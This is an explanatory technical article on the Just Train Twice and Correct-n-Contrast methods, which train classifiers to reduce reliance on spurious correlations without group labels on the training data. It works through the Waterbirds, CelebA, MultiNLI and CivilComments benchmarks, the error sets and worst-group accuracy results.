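# Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast: training against spurious correlations without group labels on the training data

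## Defining the groups and measuring worst-group accuracy

Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC; Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) are procedures for training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs or sentences into a few classes. Both address a common failure in which the classifier relies on a spurious attribute, a feature that goes with the right answer in most training examples but does not define it. The classifier then fails on the examples where that feature misleads. Each procedure trains a first model in the ordinary way, uses its predictions to guess which examples carry the misleading attribute, and trains a second model that corrects for it.

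### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs right.

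Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), favours that rule. ERM adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The background rule brings the average loss most of the way down and leaves only 240 photographs wrong. A network can learn to classify those correctly by learning what the birds look like, which would work for all 4,795 photographs, or by memorizing the 240 individually.

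Large networks can memorize their training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, until it classified every training photograph correctly. On new photographs it averaged 97.3% accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. When they prevented memorization with a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights, it classified 97.6% of the training photographs correctly on average, but only 35.7% of those in the worst combination.

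This can happen even when the birds are easy to recognise. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) built a toy problem in which one "core" feature separates the classes almost perfectly, with an error probability of about 10⁻¹¹. They added 1,200 features of pure noise and a spurious feature whose correlation with the class was only 0.8. They gave the spurious feature four times the scale of the core one, which makes training pick it up sooner. ERM used the spurious feature for most examples and memorized the rest from the noise, although the core feature alone would have been enough.

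### Groups and worst-group error

To measure this failure one has to split the data by more than the class. A group is the set of all examples that share a class label *y* and a value *a* of the spurious attribute, so *g* = (*a*, *y*). Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Liu and colleagues judge a classifier *f* with parameters *θ* by its worst-group error:

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \;\big|\; g\big]$$

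The bracketed indicator is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its expectation within a group is that group's error rate. The maximum is the highest error rate across the groups, and worst-group accuracy is one minus that rate.

The definition has hardly changed since. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also defines each group as a pair of class and attribute. Like most of this literature, it considers one attribute at a time, even though several can be active in the same data.

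### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The water scenes show ocean or lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. For each group, the table gives the number of photographs and the test accuracy Liu and colleagues measured for an ERM model whose settings they chose for accuracy on the worst group.

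| Group | Training | Validation | Test | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 96.3% |

Some papers give these counts with the group names swapped. Idrissi and colleagues list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) makes the same mistake. In the JTT paper, Liu and colleagues report that waterbirds make up 23% of the training examples, which matches 1,113 of the 4,795 photographs rather than the 3,682 that the swapped names imply. Sagawa and colleagues also identify waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) and *ExMap* (2024) both label the counts correctly.

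In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they made the images themselves, and they wanted enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy. They warn that a validation set drawn from ordinary data would be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning noisier.

The balancing also complicates average accuracy, which by their convention weights each group by its share of the *training* set. This weighting gives 97.3% for the last column of the table, the average Liu and colleagues report. A plain average over the test photographs would be 85.9%. Averages from different papers are therefore hard to compare. For example, Luo and colleagues report 90.8% for an ERM model with nearly the same worst-group accuracy, 73.2%. Worst-group accuracy avoids this ambiguity because it involves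 no weighting across groups.

Why are waterbirds on land the hardest case? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a class into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Here *x*_core stands for the features that define the class. The middle factor represents the bias from the attribute, and *P*(*y*) represents the bias from unequal class sizes. If we ignore the bird itself, we can calculate both from the training counts. A photograph has a 23% chance of showing a waterbird before we consider the background. A water background multiplies that by 3.7, to 85%, while a land background reduces it to 1.6%. Both biases work against a waterbird on land, but only the background bias works against a landbird on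 water, because landbirds are the more common class.

### MultiNLI, CelebA and CivilComments

In MultiNLI, the classifier must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The paid workers who wrote the second sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, so the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. Three labels and two attribute values make six groups. Idrissi and colleagues give the following counts for the 206,175 training pairs.

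| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

Contradictions make up 33% of all pairs but 76% of the pairs with a negation word. A classifier that has learned this correlation will tend to misclassify a pair such as "The shop shut at noon" and "Nobody could buy bread there at three", where the second sentence follows from the first.

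The negation cue in MultiNLI is much weaker overall than the background cue in Waterbirds. Only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, and a rule based only on negation would be right on 38% of the training set, against 95% for the background rule in Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues therefore classify MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance (some attribute values are rare) and do not list it under spurious correlation. A method that infers groups from a model's reliance on the cue has less information to use in MultiNLI.

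CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and gender is the spurious attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In the training set, 2% of men are blond, compared with 24% of women.

The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious attribute is the mention of any of eight demographic identities, such as female, Black or Muslim. Because one comment can mention several identities, the evaluation uses 16 overlapping groups, each pairing one identity with the label toxic or non-toxic.

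These benchmarks are old but still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

"Minority group" is the standard term for a group in which the usual link between label and attribute fails. Such groups are usually small, but not always. In CelebA, women are associated with blond hair, so Liu and colleagues count women who are not blond as a minority group, even though they are the largest group in the training set, with 71,629 images. The smallest group also doesn't always have the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI, ERM is least accurate on neutral pairs with a negation word, although entailments with a negation word are rarer.

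Accuracy on small groups is also noisy. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.3 points for their best CelebA result. A lead of one or two points on CelebA from a single trained model is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

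### What ERM minimizes and what group DRO minimizes

Let group *g* hold *n_g* of the *n* training examples, and let ℓ be the loss on a single example. The average loss within the group is then

$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{j \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j), y_j\big)$$

ERM minimizes the average over all *n* examples together, which is a weighted sum of these group losses:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} L_g(\theta)$$

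On Waterbirds, the weight *n_g*/*n* is 73% for landbirds on land and 1.2% for waterbirds on land, so the same reduction in average loss counts over sixty times as much for the first group as for the second.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) drops the weights and minimizes the largest of the group losses:

$$J_{\text{group DRO}}(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the model on that example, scaling the update by the group's weight. Groups on which the model keeps failing therefore have more influence on training. Each step takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

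Group DRO helps only if something stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Once the loss is near zero on every example, the worst group's average loss is near zero too, so the ERM and group DRO objectives are both nearly minimized. When Sagawa and colleagues trained models to convergence on CelebA with standard settings, ERM and group DRO both reached 41.1% worst-group test accuracy. With a strong weight penalty, ERM reached 37.8% and group DRO reached 86.7%.

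Even with the penalty, accuracy drops more from training to test in small groups. In the penalized Waterbirds model, it fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *C* is a tuned constant and *n_g* is the number of training examples in the group. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training fits the smaller group more closely.

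The objective also assumes that each example belongs to exactly one group. The 16 CivilComments groups overlap, so Liu and colleagues trained group DRO on four coarser groups, defined by whether a comment mentions any of the identities and whether it is toxic. Idrissi and colleagues count 17,784 toxic and 90,337 non-toxic training comments that mention an identity, and 12,731 toxic and 148,186 non-toxic comments that mention none.

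### Who needs which labels

Computing the group losses *L_g* in the group DRO formula requires the group of every training example. Training a classifier already requires class labels, but group DRO also needs a label for the attribute, which on CelebA means 162,770 additional gender labels.

Practitioners use the validation set, which is held out from training, to choose settings such as the learning rate or the length of training. With group labels on this set, they can compute worst-group accuracy for each candidate model and keep the best one. These labels never enter the loss. Labeling the validation set also takes less work than labeling the training set because it is smaller, with 1,199 photographs in Waterbirds and 19,867 in CelebA.

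Group DRO needs group labels on both the training and validation sets, while JTT and CNC need them only on the validation set. ERM needs no group labels to train, but benchmark comparisons usually use validation group labels to choose its settings too. Idrissi and colleagues stress that every method they compared depends on these labels for choosing settings.

Later papers sort methods by the group labels they use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) has separate tiers for methods with training group labels, methods with validation group labels, which include JTT and CNC, and methods with neither. Methods in the middle tier differ in how they use the validation labels. Deep feature reweighting, a later method, retrains only a network's last layer on a group-balanced validation set, so it uses the validation labels as training data. Luo and colleagues therefore place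 it beside group DRO.

People often say that JTT and CNC work "without group labels", meaning without group labels on the training data. This reduces the labelling work, but someone must still know that backgrounds or negation words are the problem before they can label even a small validation set. Liu and colleagues concede that this may be difficult in real applications.

Both methods aim to get as close as possible to the worst-group accuracy of group DRO while using only inputs and class labels in training. On Waterbirds, that accuracy is 72.6% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. Group DRO is not mathematically guaranteed to be an upper bound on test data, although Liu and colleagues treat it as one for such methods. Zhang and colleagues found that CNC beat group DRO by 0.9 points on average when CNC was given the true attribute labels.

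There was early evidence that approximate groups can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues reran group DRO on CelebA, replacing the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four true groups was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. However, the lipstick label was a human annotation, available for every training image and closely tied to gender. JTT and CNC have to infer their substitute from the behaviour of a model trained with only the class labels.

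## Training the first model and collecting its errors

JTT uses the first model's mistakes as its substitute for group labels. Liu and colleagues train that model with ERM for *T* epochs (passes through the training data), run it on the same data, and collect every example it gets wrong. This collection is the error set:

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) \;:\; \hat{f}_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

Here *f̂*_id is the first model, and *x_i* and *y_i* are a training input and its class label. Building *E* requires no group labels, but *E* is a useful group proxy only if the first model relies on the spurious attribute, so that its mistakes fall on examples where that attribute would predict the wrong class. With enough training, a large network fits those examples too, so most of the choices in this stage are meant to limit how closely the model fits the training data.

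### Why early mistakes fall on the minority groups

Networks tend to learn the easier of two predictive features first. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where 99% of the training images showed the digit in the colour assigned to it. A network trained to name the digit got only 50.3% right on test images with no link between digit and colour, against 96.4% after training on unbiased data. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so the same correlation did almost no harm to a network trained to name the colour, which got 99.97% right, against 100% after training on unbiased data.

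During training, the loss on images with the usual colour dropped quickly towards zero. The loss on the other images rose at first and began to fall only once the first loss was close to zero. Errors collected just before this second loss began to fall come mostly from images with a misleading colour.

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out how fast each feature's influence grows in the first steps of training a simple two-layer network. Let *n_c* be the number of training examples in class *c*, *n_{c,s}* the number of those with attribute value *s*, and *n_{c′,s}* the number in the other class with the same value. After *t* steps, the contributions to the output are roughly

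$$\text{core} \;\propto\; \|v_c\|^2 \, \frac{n_c}{n}\, t \qquad\qquad \text{spurious} \;\propto\; \|v_s\|^2 \, \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}\, t$$

where ‖*v_c*‖ and ‖*v_s*‖ are the strengths of the two features in the input.

With the Waterbirds counts in these formulas, the bird in a photograph of a waterbird on land pushes the output toward the correct label in proportion to 1,113, the number of waterbirds. The land background pushes it toward the wrong label in proportion to 3,442 (3,498 landbirds on land minus 56 waterbirds on land). The background therefore outweighs the bird if its squared strength is more than about a third of the bird's. For a landbird on water, the numbers are 3,682 for the bird and 873 for the background, so the background needs more than four times the bird's squared strength to outweigh it. Real photographs don't separate neatly into a bird vector and a background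 vector, so these ratios are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the first model will misclassify waterbirds on land far more often than landbirds on water.

The negation cue in MultiNLI starts out much weaker than the land background in Waterbirds. If we count entailment and neutral as one class, the difference in the formula is 7,645 pairs, or 4% of the training set, compared with 72% for land backgrounds.

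Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a result closer to what JTT needs. If the spurious feature is sufficiently stronger than the core one, an idealized network goes through a period at the start of training when it is, on average over random initializations, right on every majority example and wrong on every minority example. An error set collected then would match the minority groups exactly. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and fed it backgrounds and birds separately. Its outputs settled much faster for the backgrounds than for the birds.

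Both proofs approximate the network by a simpler, nearly linear model. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, dropped that approximation for one artificial task. In this task, the true label depends on two inputs jointly, and the spurious attribute is a single input. The spurious feature grew exponentially fast and then suppressed the true one, and accuracy approached 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. Their proof assumes that the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. It also includes a short initial phase before the spurious feature starts growing quickly, which suggests that one can stop training the first model too early as well as too late.

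### Why a fully trained model leaves nothing to collect

A model trained to convergence memorizes the examples that it cannot classify correctly from the spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues trained models this way on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and both still relied on the spurious attribute. The Waterbirds model's error set would be empty, and the MultiNLI model's would contain a few hundred pairs at most, since its training accuracy was 99.9%. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorization to a small portion of the network's neurons.

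Even when a converged model no longer makes errors on its training set, its predictions on altered images can still help identify minority-group examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) blurred each Waterbirds training photograph and flagged those for which a converged model's prediction changed. This flagged about 70% of the photographs in each minority group, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Retraining with these flags in place of group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The result comes from a single run on one dataset, with no direct comparison with JTT.

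### Epochs, weight decay and optimizer

JTT keeps the errors and restrains the model instead. Liu and colleagues start from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and use these settings for the first model:

| Dataset | Epochs (*T*) | Weight decay | Learning rate | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 1.0 | 0.00001 | SGD with momentum |
| CelebA | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | SGD with momentum |
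| MultiNLI | 2 | 0 | 0.00002 | SGD without gradient clipping |

The number of updates varies less across the datasets than the number of epochs, because an epoch of Waterbirds is so short. With the batch sizes Liu and colleagues used, 60 epochs of Waterbirds take about 4,500 updates, one epoch of CelebA takes 1,270, and two epochs of MultiNLI take 12,900.

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, is usually 0.0001 for ResNet-50, so the Waterbirds setting is 10,000 times as strong. A penalty this strong can leave examples in the error set even without early stopping. With the same penalty, Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model still misclassified 36 of the 56 waterbirds on land at the end of training. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger weight decay did not help BERT on MultiNLI, and Liu and colleagues' released code sets it to zero for the first stage on that dataset.

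The choice of optimizer also restrains the first model. For both text datasets, the best results came from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in the first stage and AdamW, the usual choice for BERT, in the second. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately and normally trains BERT much faster. At the small learning rate in the table, SGD probably leaves the first model well short of a good fit.

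Liu and colleagues varied the stopping point *T* between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that the second model's worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 epochs and lower on either side. With too few epochs, the first model has not yet learned the background well, and many of its errors are unrelated to the background. With too many, it has begun to fit the minority examples, so they drop out of the error set.

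*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) estimates that earlier methods of this kind reach 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with exact early stopping and 68% without it. The paper points out that these methods differ mainly in how they restrain the first model. JTT limits the number of epochs, CNC relies on strong weight decay, and another method uses a network with few parameters. All of them need validation group labels to set the restraint, including *T*.

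### Learning from Failure, the forerunner

Nam and colleagues had already used one model's failures to train another a year before JTT. Their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), makes the first model more biased than ordinary training would. It replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with generalized cross-entropy:

$$\text{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here *p_y* is the probability the model gives to the correct class, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss shows why it amplifies bias:

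$$\frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}(p,y)}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\; \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}(p,y)}{\partial \theta}$$

The loss multiplies each example's usual cross-entropy gradient by *p_y^q*. With *q* = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 0.1 when it gives it 1%. Examples that fit the easy cue therefore keep nearly all their influence on training, while the exceptions lose most of theirs. As *q* approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

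The second model trains at the same time, with ordinary cross-entropy and a weight on each example:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

*f_B* is the biased model and *f_D* is the one meant for use. Suppose that, for a waterbird on land, *f_B* gives the correct class a probability of 5% and *f_D* gives it 60%. The losses are 3.0 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.85. For a waterbird on water, if *f_B* gives the correct class 98% and *f_D* gives it 80%, the weight is 0.08. For each batch, the algorithm updates *f_B*, then updates *f_D* using these weights.

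LfF depends on amplifying the biased model's bias. On the coloured digits, LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%, but it reached only 49.9% when the biased model was trained with ordinary cross-entropy. That model had partly learned the digits as well as the colours, so its failures were less informative.

JTT drops most of this machinery. It trains the first model with ordinary cross-entropy and relies on early stopping and regularization to keep it biased. It then computes the error set once, and each example is either in the set or out of it, with no continuous weight. Computing the set once seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues refreshed it from the second model's errors every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they refreshed it every 50. They also found that JTT had higher worst-group accuracy than LfF on all four datasets, including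 Waterbirds (86.7% vs. 78.0%) and MultiNLI (72.6% vs. 70.2%).

Amplifying the bias can still help. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) also trains its biased models for only a small number of iterations, yet it gets better final results with generalized cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy.

### Bias amplification with a variable for each example

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, returned to deliberate bias within JTT's two-stage design. Their method, BAM, gives every training example *i* its own adjustable vector *b_i*, with one number per class, and adds it to the network's output during the first stage:

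$$R_1(\theta, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

The vectors (together, *B*) start at zero and train along with the network's parameters *θ*. The coefficient *λ* sets the strength of their effect, and *λ* = 0 gives ordinary ERM. If the network fits an example quickly, the loss disappears before *b_i* has moved far. If the example is hard, *b_i* keeps growing until it produces the correct label by itself, and the network has little left to learn from that example. At the end of the stage, Li and colleagues discard the vectors and collect the errors the network makes without them. On Waterbirds, the vectors for minority photographs had moved clearly further from zero than those for the majority, as intended.

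This makes BAM less sensitive to when the first stage stops. With *λ* = 70, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.7% after 80 or 100 first-stage epochs and 88.4% after 120, well past the range in which JTT works. With each method at its best settings, BAM's worst-group accuracy over three runs averaged 89.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.8% for a rerun of JTT. The averages were 83.5% and 78.7% on CelebA, and 71.2% and 68.1% on MultiNLI.

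Better error sets account for only part of BAM's lead over JTT. BAM also continues training the first model in the second stage, while JTT trains a new one. When Li and colleagues compared the two options on Waterbirds using the same error sets, continuing with the first model gave higher accuracy at every stopping point they tried.

### What the error sets contain

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check which examples JTT had collected. For the worst group, where ERM is least accurate, they report recall (the share of the group that the error set includes) and precision (the share of the error set that belongs to the group). The last column of the table is reconstructed from their published rates.

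| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of training data | Approximate size of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 257 (5% of training data) |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 14,000 (9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 61,000 (29%) |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 30,000 (11%) |

On Waterbirds, the error set contains 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land, or 49 photographs. If those make up 19.1% of the error set, the whole set holds about 257. We can estimate the counts for the other groups from their enrichment, which is a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Landbirds on water are 3.8% of the training data and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they make up about 27% of the error set, or 69 photographs.

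| Waterbirds group | Training | Enrichment | In error set (reconstructed) | Share of group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 136 | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.1% |

These counts add up to 258 because the published rates are rounded. The first model misclassified waterbirds on land more than twice as often as landbirds on water, in line with the early-training formulas. But more than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label. The set also contains only 118 of the 240 minority photographs. Kumar's blur test found 169 of the 240, but only 37% of the photographs it flagged were from minority groups, compared with 46% of JTT's error set.

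On MultiNLI, the same reconstruction gives a very different kind of set:

| MultiNLI group | Training | Enrichment | In error set (reconstructed) | Share of group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 2.2 | 1,340 | 67% |
| Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 1.35 | 22,900 | 40% |
| Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 1.14 | 510 | 34% |
| Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 1.07 | 21,000 | 32% |
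| Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 0.73 | 14,500 | 22% |
| Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 0.19 | 620 | 6% |

The first model learned the negation cue. It misclassified only 6% of contradictions with a negation word, against 40% of those without one. But it was wrong on nearly 30% of all pairs, and about 96% of those errors contain no negation word. Most are pairs that are hard for a lightly trained model. The error set includes 1,340 neutral pairs with negation, more than twice the roughly 590 expected in a random sample of the same size, but they are scattered among some 59,000 other pairs that JTT will upweight by the same factor.

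### Why errors also track the rare class

The error set includes waterbirds on water because waterbirds are the rarer class. When a photograph is ambiguous, predicting "landbird" keeps the average loss lower. The first model misclassified about 17% of all waterbirds but only 2% of landbirds. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for these errors. They found that keeping the waterbirds on water in the error set helps, since removing them lowered the second model's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

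CelebA shows the same pattern more strongly. Only 15% of its training images show blond hair. Blond women have an enrichment of 5.42 and make up roughly three quarters of the error set, even though the link between gender and hair colour holds for them. Non-blond women are a minority group, but their enrichment is only 0.01 because the first model rarely misclassifies them.

On CivilComments, the errors hardly separate the identity groups. Enrichment is between 8.48 and 8.58 for the eight groups of toxic comments and at most 0.09 for the eight non-toxic groups. The reconstructed error set contains about 30,000 comments, and the training data contains 30,515 toxic ones. The first model must have classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so its error set is nearly identical to the set of toxic comments.

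## Upweighting the errors: the second stage of Just Train Twice

In its second stage, JTT trains a new model on the whole training set but counts each example in the error set *E* several times. The objective is

$$J_{\text{up-ERM}}(\theta, E) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

The upweight factor λ_up is the same for every error, regardless of the example's group. With λ_up = 1, the objective is ordinary ERM. Liu and colleagues therefore expect JTT to do at least as well as ERM, provided the validation set is large enough to choose the factor reliably.

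They repeat examples instead of multiplying losses, which comes to the same thing on average. The full procedure is:

1. Train the first model for *T* epochs and collect its errors.
2. Build a new training set that contains each of those examples λ_up times and every other example once.
3. Train the second model on this set with ERM, starting again from the pretrained network.
4. Repeat with other values of *T*, λ_up and the usual training settings, and keep the second model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

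The best upweighting factors were 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA, and 6 on both MultiNLI and CivilComments. The second model trains for up to 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA, and 5 on the text datasets. Repeating the errors makes each epoch about six times as long on Waterbirds and two and a half times as long on MultiNLI.

### What a factor of 100 does to Waterbirds

If a group has *n_g* training examples and *e_g* of them are in the error set, the second model trains on *n_g* + (λ_up − 1)*e_g* examples from that group in each epoch. The table applies this formula to the reconstructed Waterbirds error set.

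| Group | Training | In error set | After repetition | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 7,015 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73% | 13% |

Before repetition, waterbirds make up 1,057 of the 1,241 photographs with a water background (85%) and 56 of the 3,554 with a land background (2%). Afterwards the shares are

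$$\text{water: } \frac{14{,}521}{14{,}521 + 7{,}015} = 67\% \qquad\qquad \text{land: } \frac{4{,}907}{4{,}907 + 3{,}894} = 56\%$$

Waterbirds are now the majority on both backgrounds, so a classifier that could see only the background would do best by always answering "waterbird", which is right for 64% of the repeated set. The old rule of matching the bird to the background is right for only 61%. The second model has to use the bird itself to do much better than 64%.

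The factor has to be large because so few landbirds on land are in the error set. Waterbirds would make up only 22% of the land photographs at a factor of 20, and 40% at a factor of 50. Their share of the water photographs barely changes, from 71% to 68%, because the errors there include about two waterbirds for every landbird.

Repetition also reverses the class imbalance. Waterbirds go from 23% of the training data to 64%.

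### The other datasets

On MultiNLI, a factor of 6 adds five extra copies of each error. Among the pairs with a negation word, contradictions go from 11,158 to 14,258, neutral pairs from 1,992 to 8,692, and entailments from 1,521 to 4,071. The share of contradictions falls from 76% to

$$\frac{14{,}258}{14{,}258 + 8{,}692 + 4{,}071} = 53\%$$

The share of contradictions among pairs without negation rises from 30% to 36%. Negation still predicts contradiction, but less strongly. Neutral pairs with negation, the group where ERM does worst, rise only from 1.0% to 1.7% of the data because JTT also repeats tens of thousands of other pairs.

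By the same arithmetic, contradictions would be equally common among pairs with and without negation if the factor were about 19. Liu and colleagues tried only 4, 5 and 6 on the text datasets, and 6 worked best. A higher factor might have helped, but at 6 the error set already makes up 72% of the second model's training data. At 19 it would make up 89%, and nearly all of the error set is pairs without negation that a lightly trained model misclassified.

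In the reconstruction for CelebA, repeating the errors 50 times raises the share of blond people from 2% to about 30% among men and from 24% to about 88% among women. The odds of being blond were 15 times as high for women as for men in the original data and are about 17 times as high after repetition, so gender predicts hair colour about as strongly as before. The class balance changes much more, with blond people going from 15% of the data to over 70%. JTT's gain on CelebA therefore probably comes mostly from making the second model more likely to predict "blond", which helps blond men, and much less from weakening the link with gender.

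CivilComments is similar. The error set there is nearly identical to the set of toxic comments, so upweighting it by a factor of 6 raises the toxic share from 11% to a little over 40%. This is close to class balancing, which doesn't require training a first model.

### Results against four other methods

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM, LfF, group DRO and CVaR DRO, which trains on whichever examples currently have the highest loss. They chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

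| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| LfF | 78.0% (91.2%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 58.8% (92.5%) |
| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |
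| Share of gap closed by JTT | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% |

The last row gives JTT's gain over ERM as a share of group DRO's. On Waterbirds, that is 14.1 points out of 18.8. The four shares average 75%, the figure in the revised version of the paper. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 85%, which the accuracies in the table do not support.

JTT's average accuracy is 4.2 points below ERM's across the four datasets. Some loss is normal when a model stops using a cue that works for most examples, but on CelebA and MultiNLI, JTT loses more average accuracy than group DRO and improves worst-group accuracy less.

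The 95% on CivilComments is the least impressive of the four shares. Liu and colleagues trained the group DRO model for CivilComments themselves, without the adjustment for small groups that they had for the other three datasets. They also note that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO there.

Most of JTT's remaining gap to group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA would probably persist even with perfect group labels, because group DRO adjusts its weights during training and JTT does not. Sagawa and colleagues used the true group labels to draw every group equally often, which gives each group a fixed weight. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, only one or two points above JTT.

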